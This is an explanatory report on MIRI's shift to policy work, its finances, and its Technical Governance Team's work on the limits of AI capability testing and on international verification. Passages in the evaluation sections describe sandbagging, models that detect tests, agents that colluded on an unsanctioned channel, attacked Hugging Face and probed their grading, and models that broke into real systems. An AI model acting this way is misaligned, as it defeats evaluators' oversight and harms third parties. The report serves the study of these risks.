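# MIRI's December 2024 end-of-year update and its Technical Governance Team

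## Why MIRI changed course and what the December 2024 update says

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. For most of its existence it did alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In 2023 it began to put policy and public communication first, and in 2024 it set up a Technical Governance Team to do technical research in support of AI regulation and international agreements. On 2 December 2024 it published a short end-of-year update on how the change was going. Most of the update concerns money, and the reasons for the change go back several years.

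### How alignment research lost first place

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, nearly the opposite of its present aim. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. From 2013 it worked on "agent foundations", a theoretical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals. In 2017 it moved to more engineering-heavy research, most of which it kept private.

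Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had hoped the 2017 push would find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Speed was part of the trouble, because he thought the field had a deadline and that research too slow to meet it should be abandoned. MIRI's research leaders were no more hopeful about most alignment proposals they had seen from others. Even so, the possible futures MIRI sketched for itself in that post were all research programmes and did not yet include policy work.

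When MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024, Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive in late 2023, explained the reasons for the change. MIRI had long thought an international halt to AI development would be so hard to enact and enforce that even alignment research seemed more promising. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, which made the time left for research look shorter. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for human-level general AI was nine years away. The public and policymakers also took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, which made a halt look more feasible. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a shutdown was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of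 extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

Bourgon set out three objectives. The policy objective was to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. The communications objective was to share MIRI's view of the situation with a broad audience, which Bourgon described as a means to the policy objective. Research would continue at a lower priority, partly on alignment and partly to support the other two objectives. MIRI did not want a permanent ban. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and noted that Soares and Yudkowsky would prefer that people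 first enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter humans.

MIRI's preferred policy is an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement that states enforce. Where the political will for that is missing, it proposed a fallback it calls an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field if policymakers later decide they must. This requires much less of a government, and an official who doubts that AI will kill everyone can still want the option of stopping it. Much of the Technical Governance Team's writing since then concerns what that option would require.

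Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he preferred it because every other plan he knew of looked worse. He favored starting before governments were ready to listen, so that there would be precedents and groundwork to build on after a serious but survivable AI disaster.

### Objections to the new strategy

Bourgon included an objection from Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, in a footnote to the announcement. Thiergart agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but she thought research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" over the medium and long term. She wanted to keep a substantial share of effort on research and hire more empirical researchers. She also wanted to redirect the research to support regulation, for instance by working out safety standards and metrics that a regulator could soundly apply.

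She also disagreed about whom to persuade. The leadership emphasized policymakers and the groups that influence them, including the general public. Thiergart thought the missing piece was technical argument, backed by evidence where possible and aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI labs. She expected more from changing minds in the labs and building an academic consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

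Bourgon published no reply to Thiergart, but MIRI's next step gave her part of what she wanted. It launched the Technical Governance Team, which at first consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett. Harlan Stewart, who had just revived MIRI's newsletter, described the team's job as examining the limits of the labs' own safety policies, looking for better standards, answering governments' requests for comment and advising policymakers. This was close to the programme in Thiergart's footnote, but MIRI did not put research ahead of public communication, as she had wanted.

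Readers on LessWrong, a discussion forum with long ties to MIRI, questioned the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. One thought the slow progress so far was weak evidence for it. Perhaps ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, many of them with the same intellectual background, and a field whose members share a mistaken assumption can look stuck until somebody drops it. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether. Another reader had criticised MIRI in 2011 for overconfidence that it could solve alignment quickly, and now suspected it of overconfidence in the other direction. This reader put the chance of doom from an alignment failure at about one half and thought that more than enough to justify a pause, but objected to MIRI's certainty. If alignment research then appeared to make progress, whether real or illusory, MIRI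 would lose its credibility and might discredit everyone else who had called for a pause.

A MIRI employee conceded that without the premise he would be much less keen on government intervention, so the strategy does depend on it. He added that policymakers need not accept MIRI's own estimate of the difficulty. They can more easily establish that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that many leading figures see a serious chance of failure. On credibility, he thought MIRI should state what it believes and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That is a fair answer about MIRI's own reputation, but it doesn't address the damage to other groups, which was the larger part of the critic's worry.

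### The text of the update

By December 2024 MIRI had condensed the argument to a few sentences. It wrote that alignment research, both its own and the field's, had gone far too slowly, and that without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research (work on the most capable general-purpose systems) "an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely". This wording is from MIRI's own site, and the copies on two forums differ in a few phrases. On its site MIRI called itself "well positioned" to spread these ideas, while on the forums it claimed "a track record" of doing so. MIRI did not argue for the extinction claim in either version, but referred readers to a short TED talk by Yudkowsky and a longer essay, *AGI Ruin*.

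The update describes the year's work in a single paragraph. MIRI had spent the year hiring and training people, and was working on new papers from the Technical Governance Team, an introductory resource on AI risk, and a book. It gave no titles or dates. It hoped to add a few more communications specialists and governance researchers in 2025.

The rest of the update is about funding. MIRI had planned to hold its first formal fundraiser since 2019 but dropped the idea because it still had just over two years of reserves, about what it aims to keep. It had spent less than expected, and the stocks and bonds that made up most of its reserves had done well. It still asked for donations, largely to learn whether the people who had paid for alignment research in 2019 would pay for communications and policy. MIRI thought the case for the new work might be easier to make because it is simpler and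 less technical, but it would have to scale back drastically if the money did not come.

MIRI reported yearly spending of between $5.4M (2022) and $7.7M (2020) over 2019–2023. It projected spending $5.6M in 2024 and $6.5M to $7M in 2025, and expected to end 2024 with $16M in reserves. At the projected 2025 rate, those reserves would last about 2.3 to 2.5 years, a little longer than MIRI's estimate of "just over two years". MIRI did not show how it calculated this. The most likely explanation is that it expected costs to keep rising after 2025, since it based the estimate on its hiring plans. For example, if it spent $6.75M in 2025 and $8M in each later year, the reserves would last about 2.2 years.

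The reserves dated largely from 2021. MIRI reported that year, in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given it tokens on condition that it spread the spending over the years to 2025. It sold the tokens for $15.6M. Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, has given $5.4M in total, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Only the foundation Open Philanthropy ranks higher on that list, at $15.9M. The table below shows MIRI's finances, taken from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The last row comes from audited accounts, which also count paper gains on investments as revenue.

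| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.8M | $6.1M | $8.6M |
| 2020 | $7.8M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $25.6M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $1.9M | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.9M | $6.9M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $1.5M | $6.5M | $15.2M |
| 2025 | $4.6M | $7.7M | $12.4M |

When MIRI wrote the update, it had been relying on money from 2021 for three years. Its doubts about donors were reasonable, because gifts and grants in 2024 came to about $0.6M.

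MIRI's forecasts for 2024 were also somewhat optimistic. According to its *Financial Statements* (2025), it spent $6.48M that year, about 16% more than it had projected four weeks before the year ended, and finished with $14.8M in cash and investments. Part of the gap may be due to accounting differences, since auditors include items that a working budget can leave out. But $14.8M would last less than two years at MIRI's 2025 rate of spending, so the reserves that had justified dropping the fundraiser were smaller than they had seemed.

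### The complaint about missing detail

Readers soon remarked on how little the update contained. One told MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had "barely any details of things you've actually done this year", and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other organisations working on AI risk. On LessWrong, another reader followed the links and found two papers by the Technical Governance Team and four media pieces with Yudkowsky, one of them a four-hour video with the physicist Stephen Wolfram. The reader asked whether that was MIRI's full output for the year.

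A member of the communications staff answered both, saying that the list was incomplete but agreeing that public output had been "quite small". The employee said much of the year had gone into "revving up", meaning hiring, starting the new teams and moving to a larger office. The communications team had mostly worked on unannounced "rock content", MIRI's term for durable material such as books and websites, and conversations with policymakers don't produce anything to link to. The employee fully conceded the point about donations, saying donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal the following year.

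The accounts support some of this. Spending on outreach rose by 85% in 2024, to $1.76M, and MIRI spent about $280,000 fitting out leased premises. The reader's count was also unfair to the governance team, which had made public, formal submissions to US agencies that the update did not mention. Twelve days later, the pseudonymous Roko (2024) asked much the same question in *What is MIRI currently doing?*, and Stewart replied that the work of changing direction was a large part of why 2024 had looked quieter than 2023.

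Mitchell Howe (2025) gave a fuller account of the media work in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, published in April 2025. Howe warned that this account was also incomplete, because MIRI was still holding back at least one large project. The complaint came up again during the next fundraiser, when a reader asked for lists of projects and their costs. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation had made its research private years earlier for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not why it published no exhaustive list of outputs and budgets.

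### Spending and fundraising since the update

MIRI spent $7.66M in 2025, according to its 2025 *Financial Statements*, about $0.7M above the top of the range forecast in the update. MIRI had named hiring as the main uncertainty in that forecast, but salaries fell from $4.31M to $3.86M. The increase came mostly from outside contractors, whose fees nearly doubled to $1.46M, and from advertising, which went from $250 to $350,000 in the year MIRI launched its book.

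Between 2023 and 2025, MIRI's research spending fell from $5.10M to $1.76M, while its outreach spending rose from $0.95M to $3.80M. MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, so the fall can't be explained by moving Thiergart's old team to another budget line. Some of the outreach money was a one-off cost for a book launch, but the shift is clearly in the direction she had argued against.

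The postponed fundraiser opened in December 2025. MIRI (2025) expected to finish the year with $10M in reserves if it raised nothing more, and its median budget for 2026 was $8M. It set a target of $6M to bring its reserves to $16M, enough for two years at that rate, with a stretch target of $10M. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that had supported MIRI before, promised to match the first $1.6M. The 2026 budget included about $3.2M for outreach, $2.6M for operations and $2.3M for research, and MIRI thought it could spend more than $10M if it grew quickly.

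Donors gave $1.8M, most of it in the last week of the year, and the match brought the total to $3.4M, or 57% of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) records that this was still the largest fundraiser in MIRI's history. Of roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before, and they supplied 62% of the individual donations. This partly answered the question MIRI had asked in the update. Past supporters were still willing to fund the new strategy, but they and the new donors together gave far less than it would cost.

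An anonymous donor then gave $2.9M in January 2026, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10M. Those two gifts are nearly four times what the fundraiser brought in, and MIRI said they roughly tripled its reserves. The gifts, the fundraiser and the $10M MIRI had expected to hold add up to about $26M, or a little over three years at the 2026 budget. MIRI is therefore about as dependent on a few very large gifts as it was after 2021.

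Some of the larger budget is probably going into advertising. In November 2026, MIRI and the agency Don't Panic launched a campaign against the race to superintelligence. It includes a video meant for cinemas, as well as outdoor advertisements planned for New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the investment but doubted that the video would persuade newcomers, since it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous.

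## What the Technical Governance Team told US agencies about testing AI

In 2024 the Technical Governance Team wrote mainly about whether tests can show that an AI system is safe. It set out its argument in two papers and applied it in six submissions, five to US agencies and one to a group of senators.

### The team and its goals

Thiergart, who had joined MIRI the previous summer, founded the team in February 2024. Barnett, a physicist by training, had worked on alignment at MIRI since December 2022. Thiergart and Barnett wrote both papers and were the named contacts on five of the six submissions. Aaron Scher joined in July 2024 to work on verifying international agreements. MIRI also lists David Abecassis, formerly lead designer of the strategy game *Teamfight Tactics*, who had studied US–China competition under Thiergart's supervision. Thiergart has since left and, according to her Oxford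 AIGI profile, now helps run a task force that wants US labs to be able to adopt a very strict level of security within one to three months of choosing to.

MIRI gives the team four goals:

- **Coordination:** make effective international agreements possible and reduce racing between developers.
- **Security:** set strong standards for protecting frontier AI.
- **Development safeguards:** make sure that dangerous development could be shut down if countries broadly agreed to it. This is the "off switch" under another name.
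- **Regulation:** improve the rules for frontier AI and identify when current safety plans are likely to fail.

The testing work falls mostly under the last goal. The team does no alignment research and does not try to inform the general public.

### Ten assumptions behind a safety test

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. The large labs base much of their safety policies on these tests. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design a "proxy task" to stand in for each, and try to get the model to do it. If the model fails, the company treats it as safe in that respect. For models that do not exist yet, evaluators look for "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and the company stops when it finds them.

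*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind this procedure. Tests of an existing model depend on three of them: that the evaluators have thought of every route to harm, that a model that fails the proxy task also can't do the real one, and that the evaluators have succeeded at elicitation, meaning they got the model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training.

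These assumptions are easier to defend for human misuse than for a model acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators only have to be better than the likely attackers at finding what the model can do. They can gain an advantage by testing versions without safety training, which outsiders never see. For a model acting on its own, there is no human to measure against, so evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit. The model might also use routes that no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the tests. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no way to justify the assumptions in that case.

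Forecasts about future models depend on seven more.

| Assumption | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every threat from the next models | Perhaps possible for misuse later on, but not for autonomous AI |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Dangerous abilities cannot arise without the precursors | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
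| Evaluators fully elicit the precursors | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Enough extra compute separates precursor from danger | Nobody can predict the gap, or whether there is one |
| Evaluators track everything that raises capability | Perhaps feasible if developers must report honestly |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | No track record yet |

They proposed that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Under their proposal, development would halt if the tests found unacceptable danger or if the justifications were missing or inadequate. They described this as a practical step toward transparency, but a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop high-risk development at once, because by their own assessment several of the assumptions have no adequate justification. That is close to the moratorium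 MIRI wants, and it follows from putting the burden of proof on the developer. They did not weigh the downsides of such a halt. A regulator who wanted only transparency could require developers to publish their assumptions without making them halt.

### What a failed test leaves open

The second paper came out on the same day as MIRI's end-of-year update. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper limit, because a model that fails a task might complete it if the evaluators asked in a different way.

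Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of flaws, buffer overflows. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. Its success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A company that had relied on the first result would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of about 14.

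This is one benchmark, and the first attempt at it may have been unusually weak. Better testing did help, since other evaluators found the missing ability. But no one could tell from the 5% result how much was left to find, and Barnett and Thiergart's argument depends on this point. They thought more thorough testing could not remove the problem as long as evaluators judge models only by their behavior.

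They described three ways the search for warning signs can go. In the intended case, evaluators find a precursor ability early enough for the company to add safeguards. In the second, the dangerous ability follows the precursor by less than the interval between tests, and the warning comes too late. For example, a company might test a model each time its training compute has grown fourfold. If a precursor appears just after one test and the dangerous ability follows at twice the compute, the model will already have the dangerous ability by the next test. More frequent testing helps in this case. In the third, the dangerous ability arrives without the expected precursor, or together with it because both have the same cause, so even frequent testing gives no warning.

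An evaluator needs to know an autonomous system's abilities and also its "propensities", Barnett and Thiergart's term for what it tends to do with them. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could fail it on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Further training can reveal a hidden ability if humans have examples to train the model on, but they have no examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Evaluators can also set a trap to see whether the model misbehaves when it seems able to do so without being caught. If it misbehaves, it is misaligned, but if it refuses, it may only have noticed the trap.

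Barnett and Thiergart still saw value in evaluations. They thought tests could in principle assess misuse by people with fewer resources than the evaluators, though they doubted that current tests were good enough. They also valued testing as basic science, as early warning of effects on jobs, and as shared evidence that can help governments agree on when to act. They recommended outside audits with the same access that developers have, stronger security, and limits set well below the level at which tests would show danger. They admitted that they had no adequate answer to what should replace testing as the main assurance of safety.

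### Procurement, the Senate and misalignment

Most of this reasoning was already in the team's submissions that spring. In April MIRI (2024) advised the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, on how to buy powerful AI. MIRI said a vendor should have to explain how its system could cause harm, why its tests measure the dangerous abilities, and why it believes it has elicited them fully. If the vendor couldn't, the government shouldn't buy or use the system, and MIRI wanted this rule to cover intelligence and national security agencies too. It added that good answers might not exist, given the state of testing. The proposal applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Almost none existed then, so it would have had little effect at first, but it would have become a near-ban on federal use as models grew. OMB issued guidance on buying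 AI that autumn, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025.

In May the team wrote to Senator Mitt Romney's office about a framework he had drawn up with Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King to limit extreme risks from AI. The framework dealt with misuse, and MIRI (2024) asked the senators to add the risk that a model might act harmfully by itself, even with a well-meaning user. Because that could happen during training or testing, MIRI wanted evaluations throughout development, not only before release. It also asked for outside audits and for security to stop a model from copying itself out of a lab. The senators introduced a bill based on their framework in December 2024, but it expired with that Congress a few weeks later.

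The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, was meanwhile preparing a list of the risks of generative AI. Its draft mentioned misaligned goals under the heading of how humans and AI interact. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), MIRI asked for a separate category, arguing that a system can pursue the wrong goals even when its user makes no mistake. MIRI also wanted evaluators to test systems as if they were working against the safety measures, and warned developers not to assume that a risk is small because it is hard to measure. NIST finalised the document eight weeks later, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The final version lists twelve categories of risk but has no category for misalignment.

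### Open weights

The first of the six submissions went in March 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had asked about models with public weights. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. MIRI (2024) argued that publishing them is therefore irreversible. A company that offers a model through its own servers can monitor users and withdraw the model if somebody discovers a new danger. Once the weights are public, it can do neither, and anyone can cheaply train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The limits of testing matter more here than anywhere else, because a developer who underestimates a model cannot withdraw it after release.

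MIRI didn't object to the open models of the time, which it thought were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. It saw their usefulness to outside researchers as a reason to make current models more open. For later models, it suggested that the government fund research access that doesn't involve releasing the weights publicly. It wanted NTIA to set a precedent that developers publish weights only when they can be confident that doing so won't cause significant harm. NTIA's July 2024 report recommended monitoring open models without restricting those then available. This was consistent with MIRI's position on current models, but NTIA did not adopt the precedent MIRI wanted.

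In the letter, MIRI roughly estimated how far open models trailed closed ones. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from December 2023, seemed about as good as GPT-3.5 from March 2022. MIRI rounded this 21-month gap to about two years and expected open equivalents of the best closed models by early 2026. The gap has since shrunk a great deal. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed ones, though the two estimates use different benchmarks and are only roughly comparable. Even so, a regulator who learns something alarming about a new closed model may now have only a few months before anyone can download a similar one.

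### A limit of one in a thousand

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models. The institute told each developer to decide what level of risk was unacceptable, taking the model's benefits into account. In its September comments MIRI (2024) objected to letting developers set their own limits. It wanted qualified third parties to set or approve the limits, or at least independent experts and the public to review them.

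MIRI also wanted the limits to be numerical. For example, it suggested that a developer promise not to deploy a model if there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that doing so leads to over 1,000 deaths. In the same passage, it admitted that there were no good methods for telling whether a model exceeded such a limit. Past deployments can't settle the question, because it would take about 3,000 comparable and independent deployments without a disaster to establish with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. The example is also flawed because it treats 1,001 deaths the same as human extinction and applies to each deployment separately, so a hundred deployments at the limit would carry a combined risk of almost 10%.

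To address the measurement problem, MIRI proposed requiring a safety case for the most severe risks and having independent experts assess it. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so reviewers can examine the reasoning. MIRI warned that a developer who only had to give a probability could assert a low figure and defend it with weak arguments. More modestly, MIRI suggested that developers deploy powerful models only in ways they can reverse.

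The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) moved partway toward the team's recommendations. It called its approaches "still nascent", warned developers that they can do little to take back published weights, and advised them to leave a margin of safety. But it contained no numerical limit and still referred to each organisation's own tolerance for risk.

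The new draft went against MIRI's main point about testing. It advised developers to consider cheap automated tests "to indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities", and to run better ones if the results were inconclusive or worrying. Developers who follow that advice can stop testing after a reassuring result from a cheap test, which is the mistake the GPT-4 Turbo example illustrates. However, the draft also told evaluators to get the best performance they could from a model and to allow for attackers with more resources.

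It is hard to say how much of this was due to MIRI. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts sent comments. SIIA, a software industry association, also asked the institute to acknowledge the limits of measurement, and the AI Alliance reported that NIST had adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations. NIST seems never to have finalized the guidance, since a March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called it a draft.

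### Reporting rules and emergency shutdown

The team's last submission of the year was about a binding rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. The rule would require companies to notify BIS every quarter about AI training runs of more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would include their plans for the next six months, then answer detailed questions from BIS within 30 days. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies qualified and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year complying. Its stated reason for the rule was to keep the defense industry supplied with reliable AI, and it thought the information might show a need to stimulate development. MIRI (2024) supported the rule partly because it could instead help the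 government prevent or halt dangerous development.

MIRI's main worry was that a company could start a risky training run just after filing a report and not have to disclose it until the next one. It wanted any company that unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold to tell BIS promptly, for example within a business week. The rule's figures support this concern. A cluster just above the reporting limit could complete 10^26 operations in less than 12 days at its theoretical top speed. Real clusters run well below that speed, but even at 40% of it the run would take about a month, so it could begin and end within one quarter.

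On the same day, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports and argued that BIS had underestimated the work, since each report would need engineers, testers, forecasters and lawyers (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). It divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and concluded that BIS expected a maximum of 333 hours from each. That figure is the minimum average, because fewer companies would mean more hours each, and five companies would average 1,000. The Chamber may still be right that BIS underestimated the work, but it did not explain how annual reports could keep the government informed about projects that take months. MIRI thought anything less frequent than twice a year would be insufficient. Its request for prompt notice of surprises would add little work, since a company that keeps to its plans has nothing extra to report.

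Both letters asked BIS to protect the information. MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy, with the highest for training methods that would help others build dangerous systems.

MIRI also wanted BIS to revise the threshold over time. In several of its submissions it cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months as training methods improve. After *t* months, the compute that gives the ability once reached with 10^26 operations is therefore

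10^26 × (1/2)^(*t*/8).

Three halvings in two years give 10^26 ÷ 8, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. A company could then use an eighth of the compute to train a model as capable as those the rule was written for, and would not have to report it. At the same rate, the figure would have fallen to about 4.4 × 10^24 by October 2026, three years after the executive order that set the threshold. The formula still leaves out gains made after training, such as better tools or letting a model compute for longer before it answers. MIRI considered training compute a poor measure of danger but thought nobody had a better one.

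The most distinctive part of the letter concerned emergencies. MIRI suggested that BIS ask every operator of a large cluster how it would shut the cluster down, where it could do so, and who had the authority to order it. It mentioned a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours because there was no universal switch. It also suggested asking AI developers similar questions about stopping a dangerous training run, and having them describe any drills they had held. From the answers, the government could learn whether a halt was physically possible, which is the first requirement of MIRI's off switch, without committing to one.

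BIS never put the rule into force. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

### Testing in 2026

In 2024 the team had to argue largely from hypotheticals, but its warning to the senators that a model could do harm during testing has since come true. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Barnett and Thiergart had worried mostly about models that hide their abilities to look safe, but a score is just as hard to trust when agents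 are trying to find out how they are graded.

Models have also become better at recognising tests. MIRI's letter to NTIA cited an early case in which Claude 3 Opus appeared to notice that it was being evaluated. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting more signs of such awareness in its newest model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Mistaking a real environment for a test can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

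Evaluators have also had successes. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models faced no active defenders and had extra access through a setup error, but the result is still strong evidence of a dangerous ability. There was an earlier warning that April, when another model became the first to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network. This resembles the first of Barnett and Thiergart's three cases, in which the precursor comes before the dangerous ability, although the warning period was less than eight months.

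Researchers have also begun to measure propensities, an area where Barnett and Thiergart had said even theoretical approaches were lacking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. The method covers one propensity in one family of models, but it can detect a model that is trying to please its grader, which an ordinary test score would not reveal.

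## How countries could check each other's compliance with limits on AI

Tests and reporting rules bind companies within one country, but MIRI's preferred policy, a worldwide halt, would also have to bind rival governments. Each government would have a reason to cheat, because a country that secretly kept developing stronger AI would get most of the benefits while everyone shared the risk of catastrophe. If neither side can detect a secret project, each has to assume the other is running one, and they may race even if both would prefer to stop.

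Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. The report came out five days before MIRI's end-of-year update. Scher and Thiergart assumed that both governments wanted a deal but did not trust each other, and that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They wanted checks that would make violations far harder, for example by making a banned training run take over 100 times as long. They worked through three example goals, chosen to show the range of available methods.

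### Finding the chips

The simplest way to locate AI chips is to count them. Each country declares its data centers and keeps a registry of the chips inside. Inspectors visit, check a random sample of serial numbers, and install cameras and exit controls so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. This proves that the declared chips are where their owners say, but it can't rule out undeclared ones, so governments would also need production records, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

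Arms control offers precedents for most of this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year, and the numbered, tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear material.

Location checks built into chips would require fewer visits. A chip responds to signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly where it is. These checks reveal much less than an inspection, but they depend on the chip keeping secret the digital key that proves its identity. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect the key from a determined state. They thought secure new chips would take at least two years to develop, and that replacing enough of the old ones would take more than another year. A secure processor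 in a tamper-proof case could be fitted to existing chips sooner, but someone would first have to find the chips.

They preferred tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced chips, whereas about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and most data center power was used for work unrelated to AI. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, needs only about 6 megawatts, so its power use would not make it stand out.

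### Ruling out an oversized training run

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing, which is difficult because training a model and running a finished one (inference) use the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart generally propose "compute accounting", in which the operator logs what its chips did, the inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned run.

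It is hard to check an operator's declared computation against what its chips performed, because chips often repeat operations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 may be harmless repetition, but it is also enough for a large, undeclared second run.

Inspectors could confirm the log by repeating short segments of the training run in a data center that both sides trust. The operator would give them the code, the data and saved copies of the model. If the results match, the inspectors have checked nearly everything about the run, including the model's design and training data. But a government might guard this material as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons, and the data center would have to be secure enough that neither side could learn the other's secrets.

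Another obstacle is that the same computation can give slightly different results each time. The MIRI Technical Governance Team reported progress on this in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (June 2026), which traces the differences to rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce. This makes it more practical to check inference by re-running it, though training is harder to check this way.

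Scher and Thiergart thought limits on the connections between chips were among the most promising options for an agreement needed soon. Large training runs normally require thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed, while answering text questions takes a few dozen to a few hundred. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. They would check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without reading any code. However, the limits could also block permitted uses, such as generating video.

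Inspectors could also measure power use and other outward signs of activity. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could easily disguise these signs, though doing so might slow its training by 20%. They expected better results if inspectors first took measurements while reading the code, then used those measurements as a baseline.

### Certifying an evaluation

The third goal was to confirm that a country had tested a model as agreed. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can run only code both sides have approved. It can produce a short fingerprint of the model's weights and code. If the fingerprints of the tested model and the model in use match, the two are the same, and neither side has to reveal its weights or test questions. In 2024 Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time and was not designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Until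 the hardware improves, inspectors could watch the tests in person, though this would expose more confidential information.

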